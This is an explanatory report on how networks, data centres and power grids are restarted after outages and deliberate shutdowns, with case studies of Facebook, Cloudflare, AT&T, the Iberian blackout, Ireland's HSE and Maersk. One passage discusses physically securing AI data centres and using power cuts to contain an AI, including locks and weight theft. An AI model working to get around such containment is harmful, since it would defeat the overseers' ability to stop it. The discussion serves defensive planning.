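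Limiting what the account can do would reduce the damage from a theft, but nobody can predict every command a recovery will need. The company should also replace the credential after each use, as Oracle A-Team does with its emergency key, so that a stolen copy stops working. In a recovery that takes weeks, staff may need to replace it several times while the normal login system is still off, so they need spare credentials in the safe or a way to create new ones offline.

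## Why is sending people to the site slow?

Once remote access has failed, a technician has to travel to the site, get through several locked doors, and know what to change. After a wide shutdown, hundreds of sites may be waiting for the same few crews.

### How an electronic door decides

An electronic door system has three main parts. The reader beside the door takes a code from a badge and, at stricter sites, a PIN or fingerprint. A local controller, a small computer that serves one or more doors, decides whether to release the lock. The central server holds the full list of who may enter which areas, and security staff use it to add people, cancel badges and watch for alarms.

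*UFC 4-021-02* (2025), a US Department of Defense design manual for security systems in military buildings, says the controller has its own processor and memory, so it can keep handling entries while its connection to the central server is down. If a technician's badge was valid when the network failed, a properly installed controller should still open the door.

It can't receive later changes, though. It will admit someone whose badge the company cancelled after the cut, and refuse a contractor hired that morning to help with the repair. Some badges also carry a certificate, and the door system has to check that nobody has revoked it. The *Physical Access Control Systems (PACS) Customer Ordering Guide* (2025) from GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, lists internet addresses that federal door systems can contact for this check. Some controllers can use stored results instead. The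 guide also describes a shift towards running door systems from the cloud, where a network outage can delay access decisions unless the building has a local fallback.

The US government guide *Physical Access Control Systems 101* sets out the choice an organisation with many sites faces between a standalone door system at each site and a single system for all of them. A standalone system usually has no connection to the organisation's wider network, so losing that network shouldn't affect it. But staff must register their badges separately at each site, and a crew sent from another city may not be on the list. A single system would accept that crew's badges, provided the local controller had received their details before the network failed.

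### Locks without power

If the power fails too, the type of lock affects whether staff can get in. A fail-safe lock opens when it loses power, while a fail-secure lock stays shut to anyone outside, according to *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). People inside can usually leave with either kind. NIH generally requires fail-secure locks on doors to high-value or hazardous areas, where a key may let emergency staff in.

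Magnetic locks need a constant current to hold the door closed, so they are normally fail-safe, meaning they unlock when they lose power. The US Department of Defense tells designers to choose them last, and warns that a power cut can leave an unstaffed site open until guards arrive.

The controller also has to restart when the power returns. An older US military specification in the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications requires it to restart without human help unless it has lost its database and software. Someone would then have to reload them, probably from the central server, which may still be off.

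### Could Facebook's staff get through the doors?

During the October 2021 outage, Facebook had to send engineers to its data centres. The company says these buildings are hard to get into and the equipment inside is hard to modify, even with physical access. Staff needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures before anyone could work on the servers. Facebook's account doesn't mention failed badges or cutting tools.

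The reports about badges come from the press. In a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, some employees said they couldn't enter buildings and conference rooms because their badges had stopped working. Security engineers said they couldn't reach server areas to assess the outage, and an internal memo listed security systems among the tools that were down. But SFist (2021) noted message-board posts, apparently by other employees, who said their badges worked. Both accounts could be true if only some doors were affected.

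It isn't clear why any badges failed. In *Facebook Is Down*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2021) said he had heard that the badges needed to contact an unreachable server. A reader who claimed to have installed many such systems replied that door controllers are supposed to fall back on their own memory, which had been standard for 30 years. Neither had inspected Facebook's doors, but if both were right, the doors were badly set up.

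There is no public evidence that a failed badge delayed the small team sent to the data centre in Santa Clara, California. During the outage, Krebs on Security (2021) suggested that failed badges might be keeping engineers away from the servers. That was a reasonable guess, but most of the badge reports concern offices.

The best-known detail, that the team cut its way in with an angle grinder, appears to be false. Heath (2021), in *Locked out and totally down*, an article for The Verge, added the claim as a confirmed report and removed it 19 minutes later, after the reporter behind it withdrew the confirmation. Niels (2021), writing to a mailing list for network engineers, quoted a correction by Mike Isaac of the New York Times, who said the team had trouble getting in because of physical security but didn't need a saw or grinder. A commenter on Schneier's blog still repeated the story the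 next day as something heard through friends, and *Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful* later repeated it as a claim.

A Reddit user who claimed inside knowledge, quoted by SFist, wrote that one group of people could enter the data centres, another knew how to log in to the routers, and a third knew what to do there. The user also said the pandemic had reduced staffing at the sites. Facebook hasn't confirmed this, but any company that divides these responsibilities for security would have to bring all three groups together in an emergency.

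### Doors without batteries at a Cloudflare data centre

A failed door system did slow a repair in November 2023, according to Cloudflare's chief executive. His *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023) describes a power failure at a data centre near Hillsboro, Oregon, where Cloudflare rents space from Flexential. One of the building's power feeds had been off since 08:50 UTC, and Flexential was running its generators alongside the other. At about 11:40, or 4:40 a.m. local time, a short circuit to earth at a transformer made protective equipment shut down the generators and the remaining feed. The backup batteries were meant to last about ten minutes, but Cloudflare's equipment began to fail after four.

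Employees told Cloudflare that three things then delayed the generators:

- Someone had to go to the generators and restart them by hand.
- The door system was offline because it had no battery backup.
- The night shift consisted of security guards and one technician, who had been in the job for a week.

Flexential hadn't officially confirmed any of this when Prince published the account. If it is right, the building had its own circular dependency. The doors needed power, but staff had to get through them to start the generators that would supply it. Staff evidently got in, because the generators were running by 12:48, but Prince doesn't say how, or how long the doors delayed them.

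Cloudflare had trouble even learning what was wrong. It noticed the failure at 11:44, when the site's two routers went offline, and it couldn't reach them through its out-of-band connection. It tried to contact Flexential and sent its own local team to the building. Flexential sent its first message about the problem at 12:28.

The doors can account for only part of the first 68 minutes. When Flexential tried to restore power to Cloudflare's equipment, it found faulty circuit breakers and didn't have enough spares in the building. It confirmed clean power at 22:48, ten hours after the generators restarted. Even a crew that has reached the right room and knows what to do may still have to wait for replacement parts.

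### Three hundred sites

Suppose a shutdown leaves 300 sites that each need a visit, and the operator has 25 qualified crews. Each crew makes 12 visits, so at four hours per visit the work takes 48 hours. In general, the time is the number of sites divided by the number of crews, rounded up to a whole number, then multiplied by the hours per visit.

That figure leaves out travel, fuel, sleep and failed visits. A two-hour drive before each visit raises the total to 72 hours. If one visit in five fails because of a locked door or a missing part, and a crew has to repeat it, the 300 sites need about 375 visits, or 15 per crew. Those visits take each crew 60 hours, not counting travel.

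Losing contact with crews makes a larger difference. According to the NZ Herald article, Facebook employees had trouble making calls from their work phones in 2021. Rogers' staff had the same problem in 2022. The table shows what happens to the 300 visits if the operator can reach only about half or a quarter of its crews.

| Crews available | Visits per crew | Hours on site | Hours with a two-hour drive before each visit |
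|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 48 | 72 |
| 12 | 25 | 100 | 150 |
| 6 | 50 | 200 | 300 |

Crews can't work around the clock either. If they work 12-hour shifts and need no travel time, 25 crews finish in four days, while 12 crews finish on the ninth day.

The situation in the last row can arise when the operator loses contact with only half of the staff. Some secure areas apply a two-person rule, under which nobody may enter an empty room alone. If the 25 crews are fixed pairs and the operator can reach 25 of the 50 people at random, only about six pairs will be complete. Letting people form new pairs raises the number to 12, so crew members need advance permission to work with someone other than their usual partner, and badges that work at each other's sites.

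A meeting place agreed in advance also helps. If 12 crews start at once and the other 13 report for work after 24 hours, the first group will have finished 72 sites by then. All 25 crews then need another 40 hours for the remaining 228, so the job takes 64 hours instead of 100.

The order of visits may matter most. If 25 of the sites carry the management connections for the other 275, one four-hour round of visits could restore remote access to all of them. With 12 crews, this would take only three rounds, or 12 hours. This works only if the other routers are switched on and need only a command. The crews also need the list of priority sites on paper, since they may not be able to look it up.

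### Security against repair speed

Facebook accepted the delay at its data centres because it judged that much better security every day was worth "a slower recovery from a hopefully rare event". The company faces the risk all year that an attacker inside one of those buildings might steal data or alter a router without anyone noticing, whereas its outage lasted several hours.

The judgment depends on such events being rare and the delay being short, and neither is certain. The Oregon site lost power again on 26 March 2024, less than five months after the first failure, according to Cloudflare's *Major data center power failure (again)* (2024). Delays also add up when each crew has many sites to visit. If security checks add an hour to each visit, they delay recovery by an hour when one site fails. In the 300-site example, they delay it by 12 hours with 25 crews and by 25 hours with 12 crews.

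Some network engineers think a locked door shouldn't delay a repair at all. The day after the Facebook outage, deleskie (2021) argued in a mailing-list message, *Disaster Recovery Process*, that breaking glass costs much less than adding 15 minutes to a failure. That might suit an office, but a broken door would leave a data centre unsecured. Jeff Shultz, whose message deleskie was answering, more practically suggested keeping physical keys to every electronically controlled room somewhere that the same door system doesn't lock, and giving the system a fallback on the local network.

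A key can be stolen or copied, as another of Schneier's readers pointed out, and some thieves can pick the lock. A guarded key box with its own alarm reduces that risk. The local fallback may also admit someone whose badge the company has just cancelled. These security risks are small compared with the benefit to a network operator of being able to enter its own buildings. Facebook's argument is stronger for precautions such as a second person or an identity check, which directly stop an intruder, than for a door that can't open without the main network.

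AI data centres are likely to have stricter security than most. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run the model elsewhere, and someone who tampered with the equipment could weaken the controls that contain the model. The US Department of Defense manual describes precautions an owner might adopt. One is the two-person rule, and another is an entry booth with two doors. The inner door opens only after the outer one has closed and the visitor has passed a second check. A guard watching by video can open the inner door by hand, so somebody has to be on duty for the booth to work in an emergency.

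If a power cut meant to contain an AI outlasted the locks' batteries, fail-safe locks would leave the building open while the AI's weights were still on its disks, and fail-secure locks would shut out any repair crew without a key. Fail-secure locks are the better choice for such a building, but guards would need to keep the keys on site and have a way to identify the crew without a phone or the central server. A printed list of names and photographs would work for crews chosen in advance, but someone on the list would have to vouch in person for a specialist flown in from the manufacturer.

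## What can go wrong when everything is switched back on?

When crews have repaired the equipment and turned it on, everything that was cut off tries to reconnect. Phones search for a signal, programs request data, and homes draw more electricity than usual because their fridges and heaters all start together. This restart surge can overload an otherwise sound network. Restarting is even harder after a widespread power cut because the electricity grid and the communications networks depend on each other to restart.

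### Ten million phones

A phone has to register with its carrier before it can make ordinary calls. Suppose a carrier has 10 million phones and can register 5,000 a second. If the phones try to register at exactly that rate, registering them all takes 10,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

If every phone instead tries at once and tries again every 30 seconds, the carrier receives about 333,000 attempts a second, 67 times its capacity. Refusing a phone also takes work, and if a refusal takes 1.5% as much work as a registration, refusals use up the whole capacity and no phone gets through. If refusals took no work, the system could accept 5,000 phones a second and registering every phone would still take 33 minutes.

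Queueing the requests doesn't help either. In the first 30 seconds the system registers 150,000 phones. The other 9.85 million phones time out and send new requests, which join the queue behind the old ones. The system spends the next 33 minutes answering requests that have already timed out.

The carrier can avoid this by letting phones back in gradually, as Rogers did in 2022. If it divides its network into 100 areas of 100,000 phones and switches on one area every 20 seconds, the load never exceeds 5,000 phones a second and everyone is back in the same 33 minutes.

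Phones can also retry less often by doubling their wait after each failed attempt to connect. For 10 million phones to make only 5,000 attempts a second, they must wait 2,000 seconds on average between attempts. Six doublings raise a 30-second wait to 1,920 seconds, which is close enough. The waits must also be partly random, or the phones will all retry at the same moments. With waits this long, a phone may stay disconnected for half an hour after the network has room for it.

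### Overload that outlasts its cause

Sometimes a system stays overloaded after the original problem has gone. Bronson, Charapko and colleagues (2021) named this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* and gave examples from years of running very large systems. These failures had caused outages of minutes to hours at large internet companies, and often resulted from features meant to make the system faster or more reliable.

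Automatic retries can keep a service overloaded after the original fault has ended. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600, and customers' programs try twice more if they get no answer in time. If a brief fault slows the service so much that every request times out, each of the 600 requests becomes three, and the load rises to 1,800 a second. The load is still that high when the fault ends. If the service is too overloaded to answer any of the requests in time, the programs keep retrying and the load stays at 1,800.

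To end the overload, the operator has to switch off the retries or cut the original requests below 333 a second, so that three attempts at each one fit within capacity. Answers then arrive in time, the retries stop, and the operator can let the load climb back to 600. A service that normally receives fewer than 333 requests a second would recover without help. One that receives between 333 and 1,000 works normally until something disturbs it, so a company can grow into the dangerous range without noticing.

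Restarting a system from fully off is a severe disturbance because its caches are empty. Suppose a cache normally answers 90% of requests and a database answers the rest. After a power cut empties the cache, the database receives every request, which is ten times its usual load. If the database is too slow to reply, the cache can't refill, so the database stays too slow. This is also a circular dependency, even though both parts are switched on. Facebook's engineers brought services back gradually in 2021 with this kind of danger in mind.

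Later research suggests the problem is common. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures in depth, at organisations ranging from the largest cloud operators to small companies. Brooker (2021), an engineer, thought the original paper was important but said it overstated its novelty, because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

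Bronson and colleagues left open how to build systems that withstand metastable failures nobody has seen before. Researchers have since tried to predict these failures. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simple model for determining whether a system can get stuck in this way. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulation to find the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable, and demonstrates the method on a simple example. A company could use such a model to decide how fast to let its users return, but it would still have to know how its clients behave when they get no answer, which is harder when the clients are other companies' phones.

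### AT&T, 22 February 2024

The American carrier AT&T corrected the fault behind its 2024 outage in about two hours, but needed at least 12 hours to restore full service. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), investigated the outage in *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*.

At 2:42 a.m., AT&T made a network change that contained a configuration error. One employee made the mistake and another loaded it, according to Converge Digest's *Network configuration error blamed for AT&T wireless outage*. The error put the network into what the FCC calls "protect mode", which disconnected every device to prevent damage to other services. The nationwide outage began three minutes after the change, which AT&T took close to two hours to undo. All the devices then had to register again, and their requests overwhelmed the registration systems.

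More than 125 million devices lost service, according to Star-Advertiser's *FCC* (2024). Over 92 million calls failed, and more than 25,000 attempts to reach 911 did not get through. If all 125 million devices registered in the ten hours after the rollback, AT&T handled an average of about 3,500 a second. Finishing in two hours would have required about 17,400 a second.

Customers probably regained service at an uneven pace. The Congressional Research Service's *AT&T Network Outage* (2024) cites AT&T's statement that three-quarters of its mobile customers could use the network by around 5 a.m. Central time that day. If so, most customers reconnected quickly and the rest waited for hours, which is hard to reconcile with the FCC's description of an overwhelmed registration system. AT&T made the statement during the outage, so the FCC's later account deserves more weight.

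AT&T gave priority to FirstNet, its service for police, fire and ambulance crews. FirstNet came back about two hours after the outage began, but AT&T didn't tell its customers about the outage until nearly an hour later, according to the Benton Institute's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*. Emergency crews could have spent that time using substitutes they no longer needed.

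Optus' routers had disconnected themselves for similar reasons three months earlier. In both cases an automatic protection turned one error into a national outage. The protection may have prevented something worse, but it also meant that every customer had to be reconnected at once. A carrier that shut down its network deliberately would face the same surge, but it could plan beforehand the order in which to reconnect customers.

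### How a grid starts from nothing

Most large power stations need electricity to run the pumps, fans and control equipment they use to start, so they can't restart on their own when the whole grid is off. Restarting a grid without outside power is called a black start, and it begins with a few plants that can start themselves. Many of these are hydroelectric, since a battery or small diesel generator can supply enough power to open the gates and let water turn the turbine.

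Engineers then work outward:

1. The first plant sends power along a chosen line to a larger plant, which uses it to start.
2. Operators connect customers in blocks as output rises.
3. The plants and customers connected so far form an island, a small grid running on its own. Operators grow several islands at once.
4. When two islands are running in step, operators join them.

Operators have to reconnect customers as part of restarting the grid because supply and demand must match at every moment. AEMO (2025), which runs Australia's main electricity system, explains that operators have to add load as generation increases to keep the system stable. A part of the grid running separately from the rest, called an island, can collapse if operators connect too many customers at once or too few.

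Restarting a power grid requires constant communication between control rooms, power stations and crews at substations, the sites where lines meet. They communicate over networks that themselves need electricity. Batteries and generators break this circular dependency, but only for as long as they last. In the sense used in the recovery procedure for a company network, a phone mast with a four-hour battery is an independent starting point for only those four hours.

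### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, cutting power to more than 50 million people in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, presents the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which published its final report in March 2026. Rising voltage caused generators to disconnect, many of them to prevent damage. This removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

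*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how the two countries restarted differently. Spain began with power from France and Morocco and added black-start plants. Portugal began with two black-start plants and later received power from Spain. The times below come from ENTSO-E's early timeline, the Spanish government's inquiry and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's final report.

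| Local time in Spain | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Both grids collapse |
| 12:44 | The first line from France is live |
| 13:04 | Power arrives from Morocco |
| 13:07 | Spain reconnects its first customers, a load of 31 megawatts |
| 14:46 | All of Spain's nuclear plants have outside power for their supporting equipment |
| 15:14 | Spain's first thermal generating unit connects |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed, after failed attempts |
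| 17:49 to 19:53 | Operators join Spain's main islands |
| 18:36 | Power from Spain reaches Portugal |
| 23:32 | About half of Spain's demand has supply again |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully back |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully back |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spain's supply is back |

The inquiry, Comité de análisis 28A, found that several Spanish plants required to start without outside power could not do so stably. They joined the system only after power reached them from elsewhere, which slowed the rebuilding of the core grid. Power Magazine lists failed attempts in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. Other attempts succeeded, and Power Peak Digest counts eight black-start islands running in Spain by 15:30.

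ENTSO-E (2025) gives the times for Portugal's two plants, which are the closest we have to a measurement of a black start without outside help. The first successful start came 3 hours 38 minutes after the collapse. Power arrived from Spain less than two and a half hours later, and Spain itself had its first outside power after 11 minutes, so we can't tell from this blackout how long either country would have needed alone. That help wouldn't be available if an emergency shutdown also covered the neighbouring countries.

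Rooftop solar also made the islands hard to keep stable, since operators could neither see nor control most of it. Spain first reconnected 31 megawatts, which equals the output of about 8,000 rooftops producing four kilowatts each. On a sunny afternoon, rooftop systems that switched themselves on in a newly powered district could destabilize an island of that size. The panel recommended clear rules for when rooftop solar may reconnect.

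Power Magazine reports that voice communication systems failed at local distribution companies and power stations but kept working at the national grid operators. The Spanish inquiry found that some distributors couldn't operate their substations remotely, even after power had returned and they had permission to reconnect customers. They had to send crews, and control centres then had trouble talking to them. In at least one case, the national control centre also had trouble reaching distributors' control centres. The companies eventually solved these problems, but they lost time. Sparsely populated areas suffered more because they have more substations per customer, and the substations are further apart.

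How well public networks held up depended on how much backup power each operator had bought. In *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, Kehoe (2025) found that strong backup markedly limited the outage at one Portuguese mobile operator, while limited backup led to widespread collapse at another. Héctor Esteban González, a telecommunications professor quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Why telecommunications were so vulnerable during the blackout* (2025), explained that a call depends on the entire path the signal takes. A mast with a full battery therefore can't connect calls if the equipment behind it has lost power.

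### How long batteries and fuel last

Spain plans to make backup power compulsory. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026) describes a decree that the government expected to approve by the end of 2026. Operators would have to keep mobile coverage running for four hours for half the population in the first year, rising to 75% in the third. More important sites would have to last longer. The 2025 blackout is a useful check on these periods:

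| Planned minimum | Would have run out at | State of Spain's grid by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours, mobile coverage | 16:33 | Main islands not yet joined |
| 12 hours, regional facilities | 00:33 | About half of demand supplied, including all of Madrid |
| 24 hours, national control centres | 12:33 the next day | More than 99.95% of supply back |

Four hours of coverage would let people call for help and find their families, but it would have ended seven hours before power returned to half of demand. Distribution crews who relied on mobile phones would have lost service during the busiest part of the work. The expert panel recommended that grid operators and key power stations have voice and data links that are completely independent of public telecoms and work for at least 24 hours. That would have been enough in 2025, but not for a shutdown that lasted several days or one in which operators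 had to wait a day for permission to begin the restart.

Generators run for as long as someone can bring fuel. A Portuguese report, described in Newswav's *'It felt like the world was ending'*, proposes 72 hours of backup for hospitals, care homes and emergency services, and 24 hours for other critical sites. It would also raise the limit on stored fuel at such sites from 500 litres to 3,000. The higher limit makes the 72-hour target more practical, because 500 litres lasts that long only if the generator burns less than 7 litres an hour, which is very little for a hospital. With 3,000 litres, it can burn about 41 litres an hour for the same 72 hours.

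### Restarting a grid without its control systems

Grid operators normally monitor and switch distant equipment through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). An attack, or an order to shut down networks, could leave them without it just when they had to restart the grid. A cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 showed that operators could lose their controls. Staff of the US energy regulator, FERC (2017), studied this case with NERC, which sets the country's grid reliability standards. An earlier review, FERC (2016), covered restoration plans in general.

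The study team asked eight utilities and grid operators to assume a blackout and a loss of SCADA at the same time. It read their plans, visited their sites and worked through several scenarios. In one, operators delayed the restart so long that the backup batteries at substations ran out and the remote controls stopped working.

All eight organisations said they could still carry out their restoration plans without SCADA, but more slowly. Their black-start plants and the next plants in line didn't need it to start. Power station staff could use their own equipment to control frequency, which shows whether supply and demand match. Without remote controls, substation workers would read instruments, report over voice links and operate switches on instruction. One organisation had already sorted its substations into bases staffed round the clock, stops on set inspection routes, and sites that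 crews would visit only if necessary.

This makes the restart depend more on people and voice links. All eight worried that mobile networks would be overloaded. They had satellite phones, but some feared that these would also run short of capacity once everyone else started using them. Most thought it important to own their communications systems, and those with backup radio systems for field crews owned and maintained them. FERC recommended longer-lasting backup power at the substations needed first, because ordinary batteries would run out during a slower restart.

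The operators said they might keep their islands separate if a cyberattack had disabled SCADA and nobody was sure the cause was gone. Another failure would then black out one island instead of the whole region. Gruetzemacher's proposal to hold systems back until checks are complete has the same purpose, but customers on the islands would have electricity while they waited.

The findings rest on what the eight organisations said about their own plans. FERC chose them partly for their competence and experience, and didn't switch anything off to test the plans. The Iberian blackout supports the general conclusion, since distributors that lost remote control finished restoring power by hand. It also gives reason for caution, because some of the plants in Spain's restoration plans did not start.

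### What computer networks could borrow

Power grids have black-start plants, which are designated to start first. Spanish law requires particular plants to do this. In Australia, AEMO buys restart services in advance to meet a standard for how much supply must be restored within a given time, according to AEMC (2025), which makes the country's electricity market rules. In the United States, FERC has approved enforceable standards for restoring power from black-start plants, coordinating between operators and dealing with the loss of a control centre.

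The eight organisations in FERC's study also plan the order of the restart beforehand. They regularly calculate whether each step of the main route would keep the grid within safe limits, and do the same for alternative routes where they can. Some also keep lists of who goes to which substation and what they do there.

Few computer networks have an equivalent. Meta's power-off tests are an exception, but companies usually decide for themselves whether to have a starting point, a restart order or a test. A regulator could adapt Australia's grid requirements for mobile carriers by asking each carrier which equipment starts first and how many phones it can register in the first two hours.

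Spain's experience shows that naming the power stations that will restart the grid isn't enough. The expert panel now wants realistic black-start tests to be mandatory every three years, along with joint training for grid operators, distributors and power stations. The Australian regulator has also made recommendations on restart testing, in AEMC's *Reliability Panel delivers final recommendations to strengthen system restart preparedness*.

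Three years between tests would be far too long for software. A hydroelectric plant changes little in that time, but Meta found that a routine programming language upgrade was enough to add new dependencies to its recovery tools. A network that engineers change every day could pass a restart test and be unable to restart a month later.

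## What have deliberate shutdowns shown about getting back online?

An operator that deliberately shuts down its network has advantages that Facebook, Rogers and Optus lacked during their accidental outages. It can choose the hour, leave a few systems running, and print the staff phone list and router addresses beforehand. It can also shut down one part at a time, checking that the repair tools still work before it stops the next.

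Restoring a network may be harder after a shutdown to stop an intruder than after an accident. Engineers can usually trust their equipment once they have corrected an accidental fault. After an intrusion, the operator doesn't know which computers the intruder reached, so it has to check or rebuild each one before reconnecting it. OpenAI reviewed its stopped jobs one at a time in 2026 for a similar reason.

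Ireland's health service, the shipping company Maersk and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover all chose to switch off their own systems during cyberattacks, but they did so in a hurry and got little benefit from having the choice.

### Ireland's health service, May 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services from about 4,000 locations, including 54 acute hospitals. Criminals began encrypting its files at about 1 a.m. on Friday 14 May 2021. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, reconstructs the response.

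Hospitals started reporting failed systems at 2:50. On a call at 5:10, network specialists decided to cut all connections within the national health network and between it and the internet. By 10:00, the HSE was switching off all its systems.

PwC judged that shutting down the whole network was the HSE's most pragmatic choice. The network was "flat", with few internal barriers, so that staff could easily reach the applications they needed, but this also made it easy for intruders to move around. The HSE had never planned or rehearsed a partial shutdown, so it had no realistic way to keep the unaffected parts running.

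Hospitals had orders to power down and wait for instructions. One, which PwC calls Hospital B, hired outside specialists and was told that the ransomware hadn't affected it. The hospital got its systems back and was providing critical radiotherapy again within a week. But PwC also lists Hospital B among the places where the HSE's investigators found encrypted files, and doesn't explain the contradiction. The specialists may have cleared only part of the hospital or missed something. A central team has reason to be wary of letting each site decide for itself, even though patients at Hospital B benefited.

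Across the country, doctors lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and scans, and 31 of the 54 hospitals cancelled some services that morning. Email and networked phones also failed, so staff switched to mobile phones, analogue lines, fax machines and in-person meetings. The HSE told the public about the shutdown on Twitter at 7:28 a.m. but did not text staff until about 2 p.m. Senior managers got clean mailboxes the next day. The first clean laptops reached staff around 19 May, when the HSE also allowed them to use personal email for the crisis.

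The shutdown was not the only cause of these problems. The HSE ran almost all its email on its own servers, which the ransomware had encrypted, so email would have failed even without the shutdown.

Missing documentation caused some of the delay. The HSE had no central list of staff contact details, no offline copies of its network diagrams and no agreed order for restoring applications. Its teams spent much of the response finding out which applications existed, who owned them, where they ran and, in some cases, what they were for. Staff often couldn't reach the recovery instructions that did exist because nobody had printed them.

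The main login system came back within days. It was also the only part of the HSE's technology with a documented recovery plan, which probably helped. Everything else took months:

| Date in 2021 | Servers decrypted | Applications restored |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | 47% | 51% |
| 20 July | 94% | 86% |
| 17 August | 100% | 95% |
| 21 September | 100% | 99% |

By July, the restoration of applications was lagging behind that of the servers they ran on. Engineers kept discovering that one application needed another. They had started with seven clinical applications from an existing list of essential services, but after a week they switched to restoring whole clinical services and everything each one depended on. A few IT specialists held much of the knowledge needed, so work had to wait for them. The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) reports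 that restoring service took 130 days, compared with an average of 70.

Security checks added to the work. On 24 May, the HSE and its contractor issued requirements that every system had to meet before rejoining the network. Staff reconnected at least one possibly infected system before anyone had cleared it. The central record of antivirus alerts might have helped staff decide which machines to trust, but the ransomware had encrypted the server that held it.

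The HSE was also lucky. The Irish government had refused to pay a ransom, but on 20 May the criminals posted a link to the decryption key anyway. Until then, engineers had been restoring systems from backups. The ransomware had encrypted some of the backups too, and the HSE made tape copies only periodically. PwC thinks that without the key, the HSE would very probably have lost data and taken considerably longer to recover. Another organisation without a key could therefore take longer than the HSE's four months.

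The Covid-19 vaccination system was offline for only a few hours. It ran in the cloud, and the HSE had separated it from its other systems for security. That separation kept it usable when almost everything else was off. Services that still relied on paper records also coped comparatively well.

### Maersk, June 2017

Maersk shut down its network on 27 June 2017 as a program called NotPetya spread through it. NotPetya looked like ransomware but seems to have been built only to destroy. Adam Banks, Maersk's security chief at the time, described the shutdown in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. He first checked whether a national holiday or bad weather could explain the strange pattern of staff logging off, then ordered the shutdown. With 16,500 servers and 65,000 user devices, the shutdown took six to eight hours.

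Maersk's shutdown was far too slow. Andy Powell, who became its security chief in 2018, said in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* that most of the damage was done within seven minutes. To finish in that time, a shutdown would have had to start at the moment of infection and run about 50 times faster. Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

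Maersk's phones ran over the same network, so they failed too, as did the barriers and gates at the Copenhagen office. Banks had an assistant write phone numbers on a sheet of paper. Elsewhere, employees formed WhatsApp groups on their own phones to work out how to keep cargo moving. Fortune (2017) reported the next day that Maersk was taking orders manually and that an executive expected to resume "right away" once the technical problems were solved.

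Maersk had usable backups, but the index of their contents was on an infected server. Maersk also seemed to have no copy of its login system, Active Directory, because NotPetya had destroyed the main version and its backups, which were all online.

One copy survived in Lagos, where a 48-hour power cut had taken the office's server offline, though some press accounts place the server in Ghana. The local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk sent its corporate jet to collect the administrator and the drive. Recovering the login system still took nine days. Banks estimates that the drive saved as much as four weeks.

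Maersk could trust the Lagos copy because the server had been off while NotPetya spread. The HSE couldn't have relied on the same reasoning, because its attackers got into a staff computer eight weeks before the shutdown and into its servers one week before. A server that had lost power two days before the shutdown might already have been compromised. An organisation has to know when the intruder arrived to choose a safe copy, and investigators may need weeks to find out.

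Microsoft found a way to unlock the infected computers, but only one at a time. Banks decided to rebuild them from a clean version of the software instead, and believes this saved eight to ten days. Maersk then had to get that version to offices around the world without a network. It planned to send the software on USB sticks but couldn't find enough in the shops. Microsoft, IBM and the consulting firm Deloitte then sent the software over their own networks to their local offices, where it was copied onto USB sticks.

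Those networks were independent starting points. If the shutdown had covered a whole country's internet, Maersk's helpers would have been cut off too. Maersk also relied on 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM, who might be much harder to get if thousands of companies needed them at once.

The rebuilt servers also needed security checks. According to Deloitte's *UK Impact Report*, a team in Britain, the Netherlands and India checked more than 1,200 new servers in ten days. At that rate, checking all 16,500 of Maersk's servers would take about four and a half months. Maersk didn't have to rebuild them all, because NotPetya attacked only those running Windows.

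The length of the recovery depends on what counts as recovered. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017) quotes the chief executive as saying that terminals couldn't move cargo for up to two days and that business was normal after two weeks. It also reports that Maersk's Los Angeles terminal was closed from 27 June to 1 July, which is longer than two days. Banks says the business took three months to get fully back online. The two-week and three-month figures may both be right, since staff found ways to ship goods before they had all their systems back.

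The cost is less certain. In its *Interim Report Q2 2017* (2017), Maersk expected the attack to reduce results by $200 million to $300 million. Banks now puts the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, not counting lost revenue. The published accounts don't explain the difference.

Maersk's ships operated normally throughout. Powell said the company had much better recovery procedures for its physical operations than for its computers, and used them to keep control of its ships and cargo, starting with refrigerated goods.

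### Jaguar Land Rover, September 2025

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped production on 1 September 2025. Its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), published the next day, said the company had responded to an attack by "proactively shutting down our systems" and was already working to restart them. In updates under the same title, JLR extended the pause to 1 October, then said on 29 September that some manufacturing would resume within days.

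The restart began with money and spare parts, and only later reached the factories:

| Date in 2025 | What came back |
|---|---|
| 25 September | More capacity for processing invoices; the global parts centre, which was returning to full operation; the financial system for wholesale vehicle sales |
| Week of 7 October | Automatic payments to suppliers |
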